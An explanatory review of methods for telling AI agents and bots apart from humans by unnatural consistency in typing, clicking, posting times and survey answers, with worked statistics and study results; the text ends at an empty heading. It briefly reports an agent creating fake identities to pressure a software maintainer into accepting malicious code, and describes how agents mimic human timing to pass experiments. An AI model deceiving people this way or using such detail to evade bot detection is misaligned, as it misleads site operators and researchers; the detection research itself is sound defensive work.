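# Unnatural consistency as a signal for telling AI agents apart from humans

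## What unnatural consistency is and where it comes from

Unnatural consistency is behaviour at a computer that varies less than a person's would, or in ways a person's would not. It can appear in the timing of keystrokes, the path of a pointer, the wording of a comment or the answers to a questionnaire. Website operators, survey researchers and forum moderators treat it as evidence that they are dealing with software rather than a person. Detectors for older, scripted bots checked typing rhythm and mouse movement before language models existed. AI agents have made detection harder because they read a page and decide what to do on it.

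An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as clicks and typing, and software called the harness carries them out. The harness gives the model the current state of a web page, as a screenshot or as the page's underlying code, and the model replies with an action. The harness turns the action into clicks, keystrokes and page requests, and the loop starts again. Many harnesses do this through Playwright, a library for controlling a browser from a program. A session is one continuous visit by a person or an agent. During a session, the page can run a small script that records an event stream, a time-stamped log of every click, keystroke, pointer movement and scroll. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website with such a script and compared seven agents with 56 students, all of whom booked a flight, shopped for keyboards and replied to a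 forum thread.

Website operators have several reasons to tell agents from humans. Some agents try stolen passwords, copy content in bulk or buy up tickets for resale. Even agents that do none of this distort visitor counts and use server capacity. Some publishers want to charge for automated access, which they can't do without recognising it.

AI use is a more basic problem for surveys, because surveys exist to collect what people think, and paid participants have a motive to let a machine answer. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 34% of participants on a large crowdsourcing platform said they had used language models for open-ended questions. The AI answers in that study were also more alike than the human ones. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than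 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, funded that study and built the detection tool. The two studies measured different things, since the first counted people who admitted using AI and the second counted responses with suspicious text. The thirteenth company's result suggests that the rate of AI use depends heavily on where the participants come from.

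One operator with many accounts can fake a crowd on a forum. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that four accounts together wrote 32% of all comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a cyber test in July 2026 in which an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 made several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

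### Regularity, repetition and sameness

"Too consistent" can mean three different things, and an observer's records determine which of them the observer can check.

Regularity is evenness within one session, such as almost equal gaps between actions or clicks that all last the same few milliseconds. Whoever runs the page can see it in a single visit because the event stream goes to their own server. Survey platforms can do the same. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026), which tested agents on a questionnaire, recorded how long each respondent spent in every text box. A forum that stores only finished posts has much less data to examine, often just the posting times.

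Repetition is one agent behaving the same way in session after session. To detect it, an observer has to link several visits to one source, for instance through an account, or run the agent many times. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) sent six agents through the same web pages 30 times each. Claude's agent, running Claude Sonnet 5, requested pages quickly and at nearly the same pace every time. Gemini's was slow but also steady. ChatGPT's agent was erratic, and 7 of its 30 runs lasted about 700 seconds. Kang and colleagues attributed these differences mostly to how each agent system is designed. An uneven pace can also be consistent from run to run, however. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) found that tempo, including how much an agent's pauses varied, was the best clue to which agent was at work.

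Sameness is likeness between agents that pose as different people. Fifty survey responses can each look human when read alone and still be too alike to have come from fifty people. Only someone who holds all the records can notice this. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an example from a telecom carrier, with data from the security company Cequence. A stream of suspicious visitors signed in, read bills and put devices in shopping carts. They all presented themselves as ordinary desktop browsers, and no single visit would have looked odd. When a new browser version came out, ordinary customers switched to it over roughly two weeks. About 98% of the suspicious visitors switched within two days, as happens when one operator updates a whole fleet.

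### Why people vary

Muscles never repeat a movement exactly. The time between two keystrokes changes even when someone types the same word twice, and a hand moving a pointer overshoots a button and comes back. Attention drifts, so a person stops in the middle of a form to answer a message. Someone who can't remember a booking number has to look for it. Over a long session, people tire, slow down and make more mistakes. People also differ from one another in skill, habits and opinions, which is why answers from fifty respondents normally vary more than fifty answers from one respondent.

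Much of this variation has a pattern that random delays would not reproduce, because people slow down at particular points for particular reasons. In the Stroop task, a classic psychology experiment, people name the colour in which a word appears, and they slow down when the word names a different colour. *Proof of Human*, a page by Roundtable, a company that sells bot detection, says agents lack this slowdown and can answer at the same speed whatever the word. The page offers a demonstration but no measured error rates, so it is weak evidence of how well such a test would work. The point about human timing holds regardless.

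### Why machines are regular

The simplest cause is a fixed delay in the harness's code. Skyvern, an open-source agent, waits 10 milliseconds between keystrokes, and Wang and colleagues measured an average of 9.5. The recorded delay doesn't always match the programmed one so closely. Browser Use, another open-source agent, is programmed to wait 18 milliseconds, but the test site recorded about 5, probably because the browser held events back and then processed them in bursts.

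Automation software adds regularities of its own. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude drove a Chrome browser through Playwright. With Playwright's default settings, each click took less than 2 milliseconds, and the time the button stayed down hardly varied. The researchers had expected the model to make agents detectable through long pauses while it computes and quick bursts of action afterwards, but they could remove all four measurements designed to catch that rhythm without missing a single agent. The comparison with humans was uneven, because the humans were solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to screen out bots, while the agents did ordinary web tasks. But agent detection stayed perfect when the researchers dropped the measurements that depended on the task. Much of the physical regularity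 therefore seems to come from the automation software rather than the model, and different software should leave a different trace.

The model matters more for wording and choices. Copies of one model share the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine its outputs. A hundred agents running on the same model are therefore more like one person asked a hundred times than a hundred different people. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) compared the ratings people and a language model gave after sentences containing "only" or "even". The model gave the top rating in every "only" trial, and its ratings barely differed between repeated runs.

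*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) measured a similar effect in games that test how far ahead players reason about each other. Identical agents clustered on one strategy. The relative dispersion, or spread, of their choices was 0.109 for a single configuration, compared with 0.200 for humans. Pooling several configurations raised it to 0.179. Sameness is therefore a much stronger signal for detecting a fleet of identical agents than a mixed one.

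Training may narrow outputs further. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) suggests that rewarding a model for predicting likely text pushes it toward probable, low-variance answers. It also attributes the low variance to a low temperature setting, which limits how much randomness enters the choice of each word. But temperature can't be the whole explanation, because the model in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* gave nearly identical answers even at 1.0, a setting that people often assume gives human-like variety.

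### Measuring spread

The usual measure of regularity is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Dividing by the mean removes the units, so the same statistic can describe gaps of milliseconds between keystrokes and gaps of hours between forum posts.

Take two invented series of intervals, an interval being the time between two consecutive recorded actions. The first is 5.0, 5.1, 4.9, 5.0 and 5.0 seconds. Its mean is 5 seconds. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.02, their average is 0.004, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is about 0.06 seconds. Divided by 5, this gives a coefficient of variation of about 0.01. The second series is 1.2, 9.8, 3.1, 0.7 and 10.2 seconds. The mean is again 5, but the squared distances now add up to 86.62, the standard deviation is about 4.16 seconds and the coefficient is about 0.83. (Some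 software divides by one less than the number of values when it averages the squares. The second result then becomes 0.93, a reminder that five intervals are too few for a precise figure.)

Real typing shows a similar gap. The students in Wang and colleagues' experiment took an average of 120 milliseconds between releasing one key and pressing the next, with a standard deviation of 79 milliseconds, giving a coefficient of variation of about 0.65. The coefficient for Browser Use was about 0.04.

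The coefficient doesn't depend on the order of the intervals. Intervals that alternate between exactly 1 and 9 seconds have a coefficient of 0.8, close to that of the irregular series above, even though the next interval is easy to predict. This is one reason researchers also use entropy, which measures, in bits, how unpredictable a set of values is.

### When agents vary more than people

A low coefficient of variation is suspicious, but a high one doesn't rule out an agent. Wang and colleagues write that human key-hold times varied more than those of any agent, but in their own table ChatGPT Agent's hold times had a standard deviation of 34 milliseconds, against 27 for the students. Relative to the mean, the difference is larger, roughly 0.52 against 0.28. This is because the agent pastes its text with Ctrl+V and holds Ctrl while it presses and releases V, so the log contains one long press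 and one short one. Three of the seven agents also varied at least as much as people in how far they scrolled.

Moltbook offers a larger example. Many agents there wake on a timer, and Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at even intervals, while a human giving it orders would break the rhythm. Li therefore chose two cut-offs, classing accounts with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the accounts with enough posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) then computed the coefficient for the 100 most active lasting accounts on the same network and classed 99 of them as irregular because they scored above 0.7. Yet those accounts were plainly automated. The busiest performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no person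 could do. Its timing was irregular because it acted in rapid bursts separated by long silences. Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments, while Li used only posts, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but Li's upper cut-off looks unreliable as a general rule.

*Autoreflection* (2026) lists other ordinary reasons for an agent to go off schedule, such as a reply to a mention, a retry after an error or a closed laptop. According to the paper, posting exactly on the half-hour, day and night for a week, can establish that an account is automated, but uneven posting is inconclusive. The same caution applies to choices. In a repeated cooperation game, *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that simulated populations often had a narrower spread of cooperativeness than people, and sometimes a differently shaped one. It is therefore usually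 more useful to check whether the variation looks like a person's than to look only for uniformity, which is just the easiest case.

### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give higher scores to sessions that look more like a machine's. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random machine session above a random human one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) separated human from model writing by how much the style varied over time and reached an AUC above 0.94.

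AUC measures only how well a detector ranks sessions. To block visitors, a website has to pick a cut-off and needs to know the false alarm rate, which is the share of human sessions that the detector wrongly labels as machine. Prolific reports a rate of 0.6% for one of its own checks, or six people in every thousand. The share of flagged sessions that belong to people also depends on how common agents are among the visitors.

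F1 combines recall, the share of agents that the detector finds, with precision, the share of its "agent" labels that are right. It is twice their product divided by their sum, and it runs from 0 to 1. Recall alone is worthless because a detector can find every agent by labelling every session "agent". Choudhary and colleagues saw this happen when they trained detectors to sort sessions into humans, scripted bots and AI agents, in equal numbers. One detector, which used only the straightness of the pointer's path, labelled every session "agent". Its recall was 1.00 and its precision 0.33, so its F1 was 0.5 for agents and 0 for the other two groups, or 0.17 on average. Its AUC was 0.50 and its false alarm rate was 100%.

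## Intervals between actions

The coefficient of variation ignores the order of the intervals, so tests for regular timing also use measures that account for order. Researchers built the first such tests to find scripted bots in chat rooms and on Twitter, where timestamps were often the best evidence they had. The same calculations work on an AI agent's clicks, although agents have their own timing patterns.

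### From bins to conditional entropy

Entropy applies to categories, so the intervals first have to be sorted into bins, such as "under 2 seconds" and "2 to 5 seconds". It helps to choose bin edges that would divide the intervals of a reference group, such as ordinary human users, about equally. Bins of equal width work badly for people because most of their intervals are short and a few are extremely long, so nearly all of them land in the first bin. Edges chosen to divide the tested series itself into equal shares also work badly, because they make almost any series look maximally unpredictable.

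The next step is to find the share p of intervals that fall in each bin. The entropy, in bits, is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all the bins. If every interval falls in the same bin, p is 1, its logarithm is 0 and so is the entropy. Two equally full bins give 1 bit, four give 2 bits and five give 2.32.

A program that alternates between short and long waits has half its intervals in the short bin and half in the long bin, so its entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two bins. A program that tossed a fair coin to choose each wait would score the same.

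Conditional entropy measures how unpredictable the next interval is when the previous ones are known. If only one previous interval is known, it equals the entropy of pairs of neighbouring intervals minus the entropy of single intervals. In the alternating series, only two pairs occur, short-long and long-short, each half the time. The entropy of pairs is therefore also 1 bit, and the conditional entropy is 1 − 1 = 0. The coin-tossing program produces all four possible pairs equally often, so its pairs have an entropy of 2 bits and its conditional entropy is 2 − 1 = 1. If the previous m − 1 intervals are known, the conditional entropy is the entropy of runs of m intervals minus the entropy of runs of m − 1.

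Longer runs reveal longer patterns, but they need far more data. Suppose a person's ten intervals fall into five bins in this order: 3, 1, 5, 2, 2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 4. Each bin occurs twice, so the entropy is 2.32 bits, the highest possible value. But no pair of neighbours occurs more than once, so no pair is followed by two different values, and the conditional entropy of the third interval given the first two is 0. Perfectly regular intervals would give the same result. The value is 0 here because ten intervals contain only nine pairs of neighbours, too few to cover the 25 possible pairs, let alone repeat them.

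*Measurement and Classification of Humans and Bots in Internet Chat* (Gianvecchio, Xie and colleagues, 2008) uses a correction for this problem that adds a penalty to the conditional entropy, equal to the share of runs that occur only once multiplied by the ordinary entropy. In the example, every run of three is unique, so the penalty is 1 × 2.32 and the corrected value is 2.32 bits. Ten alternating intervals contain no unique pairs, so their penalty is 0 and their corrected value correctly stays at 0. The procedure repeats the calculation for longer and longer runs and keeps the lowest result.

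### Chat bots on timers

Gianvecchio and colleagues tested these measures on Yahoo! chat, a public chat service full of spam bots. They collected 1,440 hours of logs from 21 chat rooms in August and November 2007 and spent about 100 hours reading them to label each user as human, bot or ambiguous. Users who gave specific, intelligent replies counted as human, a criterion that would not work today because language models can give such replies too. The researchers found 14 types of bot and sorted them into four groups by behavior.

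Periodic bots posted on a fixed timer, such as about every 40 or 105 seconds. Random bots varied the delay, with some choosing among 40, 64 and 88 seconds and others picking any delay from 45 to 125 seconds. Responder bots waited for a trigger in another user's message, such as a question mark. Replay bots also posted on a timer, but copied other users' phrases to seem human.

Each test used a sample of 100 messages. For plain entropy the researchers sorted the delays into 256 bins, but for corrected conditional entropy they used only five. Five bins allow 25 pairs, while 256 bins allow 65,536, far more than 100 messages could fill. They set each cut-off so that about 1% of the human samples in the first half of the logs would fall below it, so the method needed no examples of bots. They then tested it on the second half.

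| Group | Flagged by entropy of delays | Flagged by corrected conditional entropy of delays |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic bots | 172 of 172 | 172 of 172 |
| Random bots | 177 of 177 | 158 of 177 |
| Replay bots | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Responder bots | 1 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Humans | 7 of 1,713 | 11 of 1,713 |

Random delays did little to hide the bots, because people in a chat room send many messages in quick succession and then sometimes fall silent for a long while. A delay drawn evenly from 45 to 125 seconds is never very short or very long. The 19 random bots that conditional entropy missed had delays in a range close to the human one, and their sequences of delays were sometimes about as hard to predict as human ones.

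Responder bots evaded detection by timing because they send messages only in reply to humans, so the gaps between their messages depend on the gaps between human ones. The researchers detected all 30 by applying corrected conditional entropy to the length of the messages, which the bots assembled from templates. Using both timing and length, the system detected every bot sample and wrongly flagged 17 of the 1,713 human samples (1.0%).

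Timing was especially useful against new bots. A text classifier trained on the August bots found only 14 of the 51 periodic bots and 1 of the 40 replay bots in November, because the bots' wording had changed. When trained on labels from the entropy tests instead, the classifier found all of these bots and wrongly flagged one human sample. However, the timing tests missed responder bots, which are the type most similar to an AI agent that answers other people's messages.

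### Clock times on Twitter

Researchers studying Twitter also looked at the clock times of posts, a method Zhang and Paxson proposed in 2011. According to *Broker Bots* (2014), they reasoned that bots post through job schedulers, which start tasks at set times or intervals, and that this leaves patterns ordinary users don't produce. Clock times can reveal a schedule that isn't visible in the intervals between posts. For example, a program that runs on the hour but randomly skips some hours leaves very uneven gaps between its posts, yet they all come at the top of the hour.

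The usual tool is the chi-square test, which compares the number of posts in each part of a minute or an hour with the number expected if posts were spread evenly. The test squares the difference between the two numbers for each part, divides it by the expected number, and adds up the results. If an account has posted 40 times, each quarter of the minute should hold about 10 posts. Actual counts of 12, 9, 8 and 11 give a sum of 1.0, while counts of 37, 1, 1 and 1 give 97.2. Chance alone would produce a sum above 7.8 only about one time in twenty, so an account with a sum of 97.2 almost certainly follows a schedule.

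A sum close to zero can be suspicious too. A program that posts every 61 seconds lands one second later in the minute each time, so after 60 posts it has used every second exactly once, which is very unlikely for a person. *Identification of Twitter Bots Based on an Explainable Machine Learning Framework* (2021) treats both extremely uneven and extremely even posting times as signs of automation, but uses timing as only one of several inputs because bots had come to resemble human users more closely.

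Grier, Thomas and colleagues (2010), in *@spam*, combined the chi-square test with a test for repeated text and ran them on accounts that had posted spam links. Most of the accounts passed both. The researchers took this as a sign that spammers were stealing real people's accounts. They also had other evidence, such as a decoy account that spammers took over after its login details had gone to a phishing site. A stolen account has years of human timing in its history, so a few spam posts barely change the statistics.

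Some legitimate accounts also mix human and automated activity. *Who is Tweeting on Twitter*, which examined more than 500,000 accounts, added "cyborg" to the categories of human and bot and used entropy as one of four components in its classifier. Lundberg, Nordqvist and Matosevic (2018), in *On-the-fly Detection of Autogenerated Tweets*, avoided the problem of mixed accounts by judging single tweets. Their system recognised about 98% of automatically generated tweets in a set of 5,000. Because a single tweet has no intervals, the system had to download a user's earlier tweets to check for periodic posting, which took about 15 seconds per user. For users it hadn't seen before, it had to rely on the tweet's text and metadata.

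Other studies described what human posting looks like. *Russian trolls speaking Russian* (2020) used a measure called burstiness, which is the standard deviation of the intervals minus their mean, divided by the standard deviation plus the mean. Dividing everything by the mean shows how burstiness B depends on the coefficient of variation c:

B = (c − 1) / (c + 1)

Perfectly even posting has a burstiness of −1. Events that occur at random at a constant average rate have a coefficient of variation of 1 and a burstiness of 0. The paper gives a burstiness of about 0.2 to 0.4 for ordinary Twitter users, which corresponds to a coefficient of variation between 1.5 and 2.3. Their posting is more irregular than random events because they post in bouts and then stop to sleep or work.

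The burstiness of the troll accounts led the researchers to suspect that the trolls used scheduling tools. They pooled all the trolls' intervals for each year from 2014 to 2017, found repeating cycles, and concluded that some trolls had used tools with the same or similar settings. Automated tweets rarely made up more than half of a troll's output, so the trolls probably also posted by hand.

Tavares and Faisal (2013), in *Scaling-Laws of Human Broadcast Communication Enable Distinction between Human, Corporate and Robot*, found that the frequency of long gaps between human users' actions fell off as a power law. Under a power law, doubling the length of a gap always divides its frequency by the same factor, so very long gaps are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. The frequency of long gaps followed a different pattern for automated accounts and professionally managed ones,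 and the researchers could reliably tell the three kinds of account apart.

The evidence for timing as a signal is mixed. *Broker Bots* plotted the mean and standard deviation of the delays between tweets during major news events, and the plots looked similar for bots and other accounts. The events probably set the pace, since people and bots were reacting to the same news. If so, a timing test works best when nothing outside the account affects when it posts.

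### Moltbook's heartbeat

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the accounts were supposed to be machines, and the problem was to find the ones that humans were steering. Most accounts ran on OpenClaw, a harness whose built-in "heartbeat" wakes the agent every four hours or more to look at the site and decide whether to post. Li's test treated evenly spaced posts as the sign of an agent left to its heartbeat. It covered the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts and excluded comments, because an agent may write them in reaction to others. The median coefficient of variation of the intervals between posts was 1.08, and 29.9% of the accounts fell between the two cut-offs and got no clear label.

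After a security breach, the site then went offline for about 44 hours and cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. If attentive humans were behind the irregular accounts, those accounts should have come back first, and they did. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This is fairly good evidence that irregular accounts had attentive owners. But an owner can notice an outage, reconnect the agent within minutes and then leave it to write on its own.

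Li also compared the timing labels with promotional wording in the posts and with the owners' Twitter profiles, assuming that both would reflect human influence. Neither correlated significantly with the labels (P = 0.20 and P = 0.42). Li suggests that timing and content capture different aspects of human involvement, since an owner can have an agent post advertisements on a regular schedule. That may be right, but the same result could also occur if the timing labels were a poor measure of human steering. Li's main evidence is therefore the shutdown.

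The coefficient is also less reliable for short series. An account with five posts has only four intervals, and their coefficient can't exceed 2, even if three are almost zero and the fourth is a week, so the account can never enter Li's most irregular group, which starts above 2. A single interruption can also distort the result. If an agent posts exactly every four hours, 20 times in a row, and then has one gap of 44 hours because the site is down, its coefficient is 1.44, and it counts as human-influenced unless the analyst removes the gap. The result can also change with the length of observation. Li reports that some accounts that looked regular over a shorter window turned out irregular over the full fourteen days.

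The median interval between actions helps with the opposite error, mistaking a machine's bursts for human irregularity. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined it alongside the coefficient. The busiest long-lived accounts on Moltbook had median intervals below four minutes, many of them below one minute. A person might keep up that pace for an evening but is very unlikely to sustain it for tens of thousands of actions.

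### Pauses and bursts in AI agents

During a web session, nothing happens on the page while an agent's model computes. The next action may then set off several events at once. For example, clicking a search box and typing a word produces a click, a change of focus and a series of key presses. The resulting event stream has a long gap, several tiny ones, and another long gap.

The coefficient of variation can easily make this pattern look human. Suppose an agent always pauses for 2.5 seconds and then produces four intervals of 0.05 seconds. The mean interval is 0.54 seconds, the standard deviation is 0.98 and the coefficient is 1.81, in the middle of the range for ordinary Twitter users, even though the sequence never changes. With two bins, long and short, the entropy is 0.72 bits. Knowing the previous interval lowers it only to 0.65, because a short interval may be followed by another short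 one or by the pause. Knowing the four previous intervals makes the next one fully predictable and lowers the conditional entropy to 0. The length of a real burst depends on the text the agent types, so no agent would score exactly 0, but the example shows why a test should use more than one previous interval.

Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, published measurements of such pauses in 2026. Agent sessions often had gaps of two to three seconds with no mouse activity, which Akamai attributes to the model "thinking" between actions. The sessions contained little besides clicks and pointer movements straight to a target. People also pause for two or three seconds to read a sentence, so one such gap isn't unusual, but repeated gaps with no stray movement between them are suspicious. The gaps will shorten as models get faster. Choudhary and colleagues found that a detector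 may not need the pauses at all.

Most of the human sessions that Akamai's classifier mistook for agents were visits in which someone opened a page, clicked one link and left. Akamai calls these "genuine edge cases" because the visitors behaved as directly as an agent would. It expects the classifier to do better if it is also given the mean and standard deviation of the intervals. That could help with longer sessions, but a visit with one click has hardly any intervals to average. Each verdict in the chat study required 100 messages, and many website visits end long before 100 events.

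### Telling models apart by tempo

*Known By Their Actions*, from May 2026, is the most detailed study of agents' intervals so far. It examines how a website that already knows its visitor is an agent could identify the language model behind it. The study included no human sessions, so its scores don't measure how well timing separates agents from people.

Researchers ran 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, through four sets of tasks. In two sets, the models answered questions using Wikipedia, and in the other two they looked for products on Amazon. Every model did each of the 1,050 tasks once through the same harness, Midscene.js, which gives the model screenshots of the page. A script on each page recorded the event stream. The researchers reduced each session to 41 numbers and trained a classifier, built from many small decision trees, to identify the model.

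The headline F1 score of 0.96 is for one easily recognised model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one of the Wikipedia sets. The average across all 14 models was between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the task set, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. GLM-4.6V-Flash was the hardest to recognise, with an F1 of 0.45 on one of the shopping sets. More capable models were neither easier nor harder to identify than weaker ones.

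The classifier relied mostly on timing, especially the standard deviation of the intervals between actions, the average time between clicks and the time before the first action. One of its 41 inputs compared the average interval in the second half of a session with that in the first half, to catch agents that slow down as their record of past actions grows. Adding random delays between actions made the classifier less accurate at first, but retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of the lost accuracy.

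The average F1 for recognition rose from 0.27 after 10 events to 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, close to the 0.75 for complete sessions. A website that wants to treat models differently will therefore often have served most of the pages before it can make a good guess.

The most important limit is that the classifier learns how each model behaves in a particular harness, and this doesn't carry over to another. The researchers repeated the experiment for six of the models with Browser Use, a harness that gives the model the text of the page as well as screenshots. F1 was about 0.8 when the training and test sessions came from the same harness, but fell to between 0.10 and 0.21 when they came from different ones. Guessing among six models would give 0.17. Training on a mixture of both harnesses brought F1 back to between 0.74 and 0.81. Performance also dropped when the website changed, with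 a classifier trained on Wikipedia sessions and tested on Amazon ones reaching only 0.30.

Timing was a much more reliable signal when the researchers changed the inference engine, the program that runs a model on a server. They ran three open models on two engines, and a classifier trained only on timing from one engine scored between 0.80 and 0.85 on the other. The timing therefore doesn't come just from the engine. It may depend on model size or on how much text the model writes before it acts. The researchers didn't vary the graphics chips or server location, though, and either could change the pauses.

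Models missing from the training data were harder still. The researchers left out one model at a time and tested whether the classifier could flag its sessions as unfamiliar. For most models the AUC was above 0.60, and for GPT-5.4 it reached 0.84 on one task set. For Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify when it was in the training data, the AUC was below 0.5 on three of the four sets, meaning its sessions tended to score as more familiar than those of models in the training data. All this suggests that agents have no single tempo for a website to look for. A detector trained to separate people from a few known agents could well miss an agent with a new model or harness, although only a test with human sessions could show how often.

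### Response times in online experiments

Psychologists who run experiments online have more evidence to judge from than most websites, because they control what each participant sees and record how long every response takes. In simple tasks, human response times have a lopsided distribution. Nerves and muscles need at least a fraction of a second to respond. Most responses come soon after that minimum, but some come much later because attention wanders, and these form a long tail. Delays that a program draws from a symmetrical bell curve will lack that tail.

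People also tend to slow down after a mistake. Like the alternating series above, this pattern depends on the order of the delays, so a histogram of response times can't show it. A program that copied the human distribution exactly would still lack the pattern if it drew each delay independently of what had just happened.

How well agents imitate these patterns became a practical question in 2026, when several studies reported that agents could complete classic laboratory tasks. *Of Bots and Men*, by Link, Özüdoğru and colleagues, tested an agent on the maze task, an experiment on how people read. Participants read a sentence one word at a time, choosing at each step between two words, only one of which continues the sentence sensibly. The researchers gave the agent a link to the experiment and asked it to behave like a human, with human-like response times and about 95% accuracy. They supplied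 no code, but the agent could write its own.

On average, the agent's accuracy and response times were very similar to those of people, but differences appeared at particular words. People slow down at the end of a sentence as they put its meaning together, and the agent slowed down more than they do. People also slow down in a certain part of sentences with nested clauses, as a theory of human memory predicts, but the agent didn't. It reproduced the general pattern of human reading times without the effects that the experiment was designed to measure.

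The researchers then tried to detect agents automatically from response times, accuracy and the effects of individual words. They first trained a classifier only on human data and had it flag any participant who didn't resemble the humans. It caught every agent, but its precision was 0.35, so about two out of three participants it flagged were people.

That result supports the psychologist Andrey Chetverikov's argument that unusual response times do not imply bots. He made it in a 2026 reply to Van der Stigchel and colleagues, who had asked whether online experiments would run into the same trouble as online surveys. Link and colleagues cite him when they say that no single measure is enough to classify a participant, and they agree that people can produce unusual patterns too. A participant may be tired, be interrupted by a phone call or press keys at random to finish sooner. Researchers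 may have good reason to exclude such data even though it came from a human.

Link and colleagues got around this by adding a second classifier, trained on examples of both humans and agents. Together the two classifiers found every agent and flagged no humans. When the researchers told the agents to imitate people on all the measures they were using, the classifiers still found 90% of the agents and flagged no humans. The second classifier had the advantage of being trained on examples of this kind of agent, which a researcher facing an unfamiliar one would not have.

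## Typing rhythm

Typing gives a website more timing data than clicking does, because every character produces both a key press and a release. The study of these timings, called keystroke dynamics, grew out of an idea from telegraphy. Nineteenth-century telegraph operators recognized one another by "fist", the personal rhythm of each operator's Morse code. During the Second World War, military listeners tracked individual ships by their operators' fists.

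The basic measurements are hold time, which is how long a key stays pressed, and inter-key time, which is the time between one keystroke and the next. Researchers define inter-key time in several ways, because it can start when the first key is pressed or released and end when the second is pressed or released. *A Review of Several Keystroke Dynamics Methods* (2025) counts six timings for any two consecutive keystrokes, two hold times and four inter-key times. Most studies measure from press to press or from release to press, which differ by the first key's hold time. In one record that Killourhy and Maxion published in *Keystroke Dynamics*, a typist held the full stop for 149.1 milliseconds and pressed the next key 248.8 milliseconds after releasing it, so the two presses were 397.9 milliseconds apart.

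Mixing up the definitions can make similar typists look very different. Wang and colleagues measured from release to press, as did *TypeNet* (2020), a system for recognising people by their typing. The students in Wang and colleagues' study averaged 120 milliseconds. Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018), in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, measured from press to press and found an average of 239 milliseconds among 168,960 volunteers. Adding the students' average hold time of 97 milliseconds gives a press-to-press average of about 218, so the two groups typed at similar speeds.

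The release-to-press time can also be negative. Suppose someone presses T, presses H 90 milliseconds later and releases T 30 milliseconds after that. The hold time of T is 120 milliseconds, the press-to-press time is 90, and the release-to-press time is −30.

### How people type

In the study by Dhakal and colleagues, volunteers from a typing-test website each copied 15 English sentences. How long they held each key varied much less from person to person than the time between key presses. The fastest tenth of typists averaged 122 milliseconds between presses and the slowest tenth 481, a fourfold difference. The same two groups held each key for 104 and 129 milliseconds, respectively.

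Fast typists often press a key before releasing the previous one. The volunteers did this for 25% of keys on average, usually with an overlap of about 30 milliseconds. The share was 50% in the fastest tenth and 8% in the slowest tenth. Researchers had paid little attention to this habit, partly because the classic studies of typing used mechanical typewriters, which didn't allow it.

Typing rhythm also depends on which letters are typed. Most people type a pair of letters 5 to 20 milliseconds faster when each hand types one of them, but the slowest typists take 20 to 28 milliseconds longer over such pairs. Slow typists type double letters such as "ll" more than 150 milliseconds faster than other pairs, because the finger is already in place, while fast typists are 20 to 40 milliseconds slower on them. In *EntropyTyping Draft*, about 350 typists copied English text and slowed down at the first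 letter of a word and again in the middle. They slowed more when the next letter was harder to predict, based on a large database of text. A program that waits a fixed or random time before every letter would show none of these effects.

People make mistakes and fix them. Backspace and delete accounted for 6.3% of the volunteers' keystrokes, or a little over two per sentence. This share also varied widely between typists, averaging 3.4% in the fastest tenth and 9.1% in the slowest.

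### Recognising a person and recognising a machine

Most research on keystroke dynamics has tried to verify that the person typing is the account's owner. For example, Killourhy and Maxion built a benchmark for a 2009 paper by having 51 people type the same ten-character password 400 times each. They spread the typing over eight sessions at least a day apart, because a person's typing changes from day to day. They trained each of 14 detectors on one person's first 200 repetitions, then tested it on that person's remaining 200 and on five attempts by each of the other 50 people.

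The researchers found the cut-off at which a detector rejected the real owner as often as it accepted an impostor, and averaged the error rate at that point over all 51 people. The best detector had an error rate of 9.6%. It added up how far each timing lay from the owner's average, giving more weight to timings that the owner usually kept steady. Eleven of the others had error rates between 10% and 22%, and the remaining two did much worse.

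Telling two people apart is harder in one respect than telling a person from an AI agent, so an error rate of almost 10% is not directly comparable to the near-perfect scores in studies of AI agents. Two people can easily type a password with similar rhythms, but a steady gap of 5 milliseconds between keys is impossible for a human typist.

Detecting a machine is in other ways harder than checking a person's identity. Lotto, Marchiori and Conti (2026), in *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk*, study USB devices that pose as keyboards and type commands into a computer. They point out that a machine detector has to accept every person it has never seen, without any record of how they type, whereas an identity check may be right to reject them because they don't own the account. Machine detectors are also easier to fool, since an imitator can use any rhythm that looks human and doesn't have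 to match a particular person's.

Lotto and colleagues found that simple classifiers could separate human timings from computer-generated ones using only hold times and release-to-press times. The input did not include which keys were pressed, so a website could run a similar test without storing what its visitors write. Performance depended mainly on whether the training data included sufficiently different kinds of generated timing, and much less on the classifier's complexity.

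### Seven agents and 56 students

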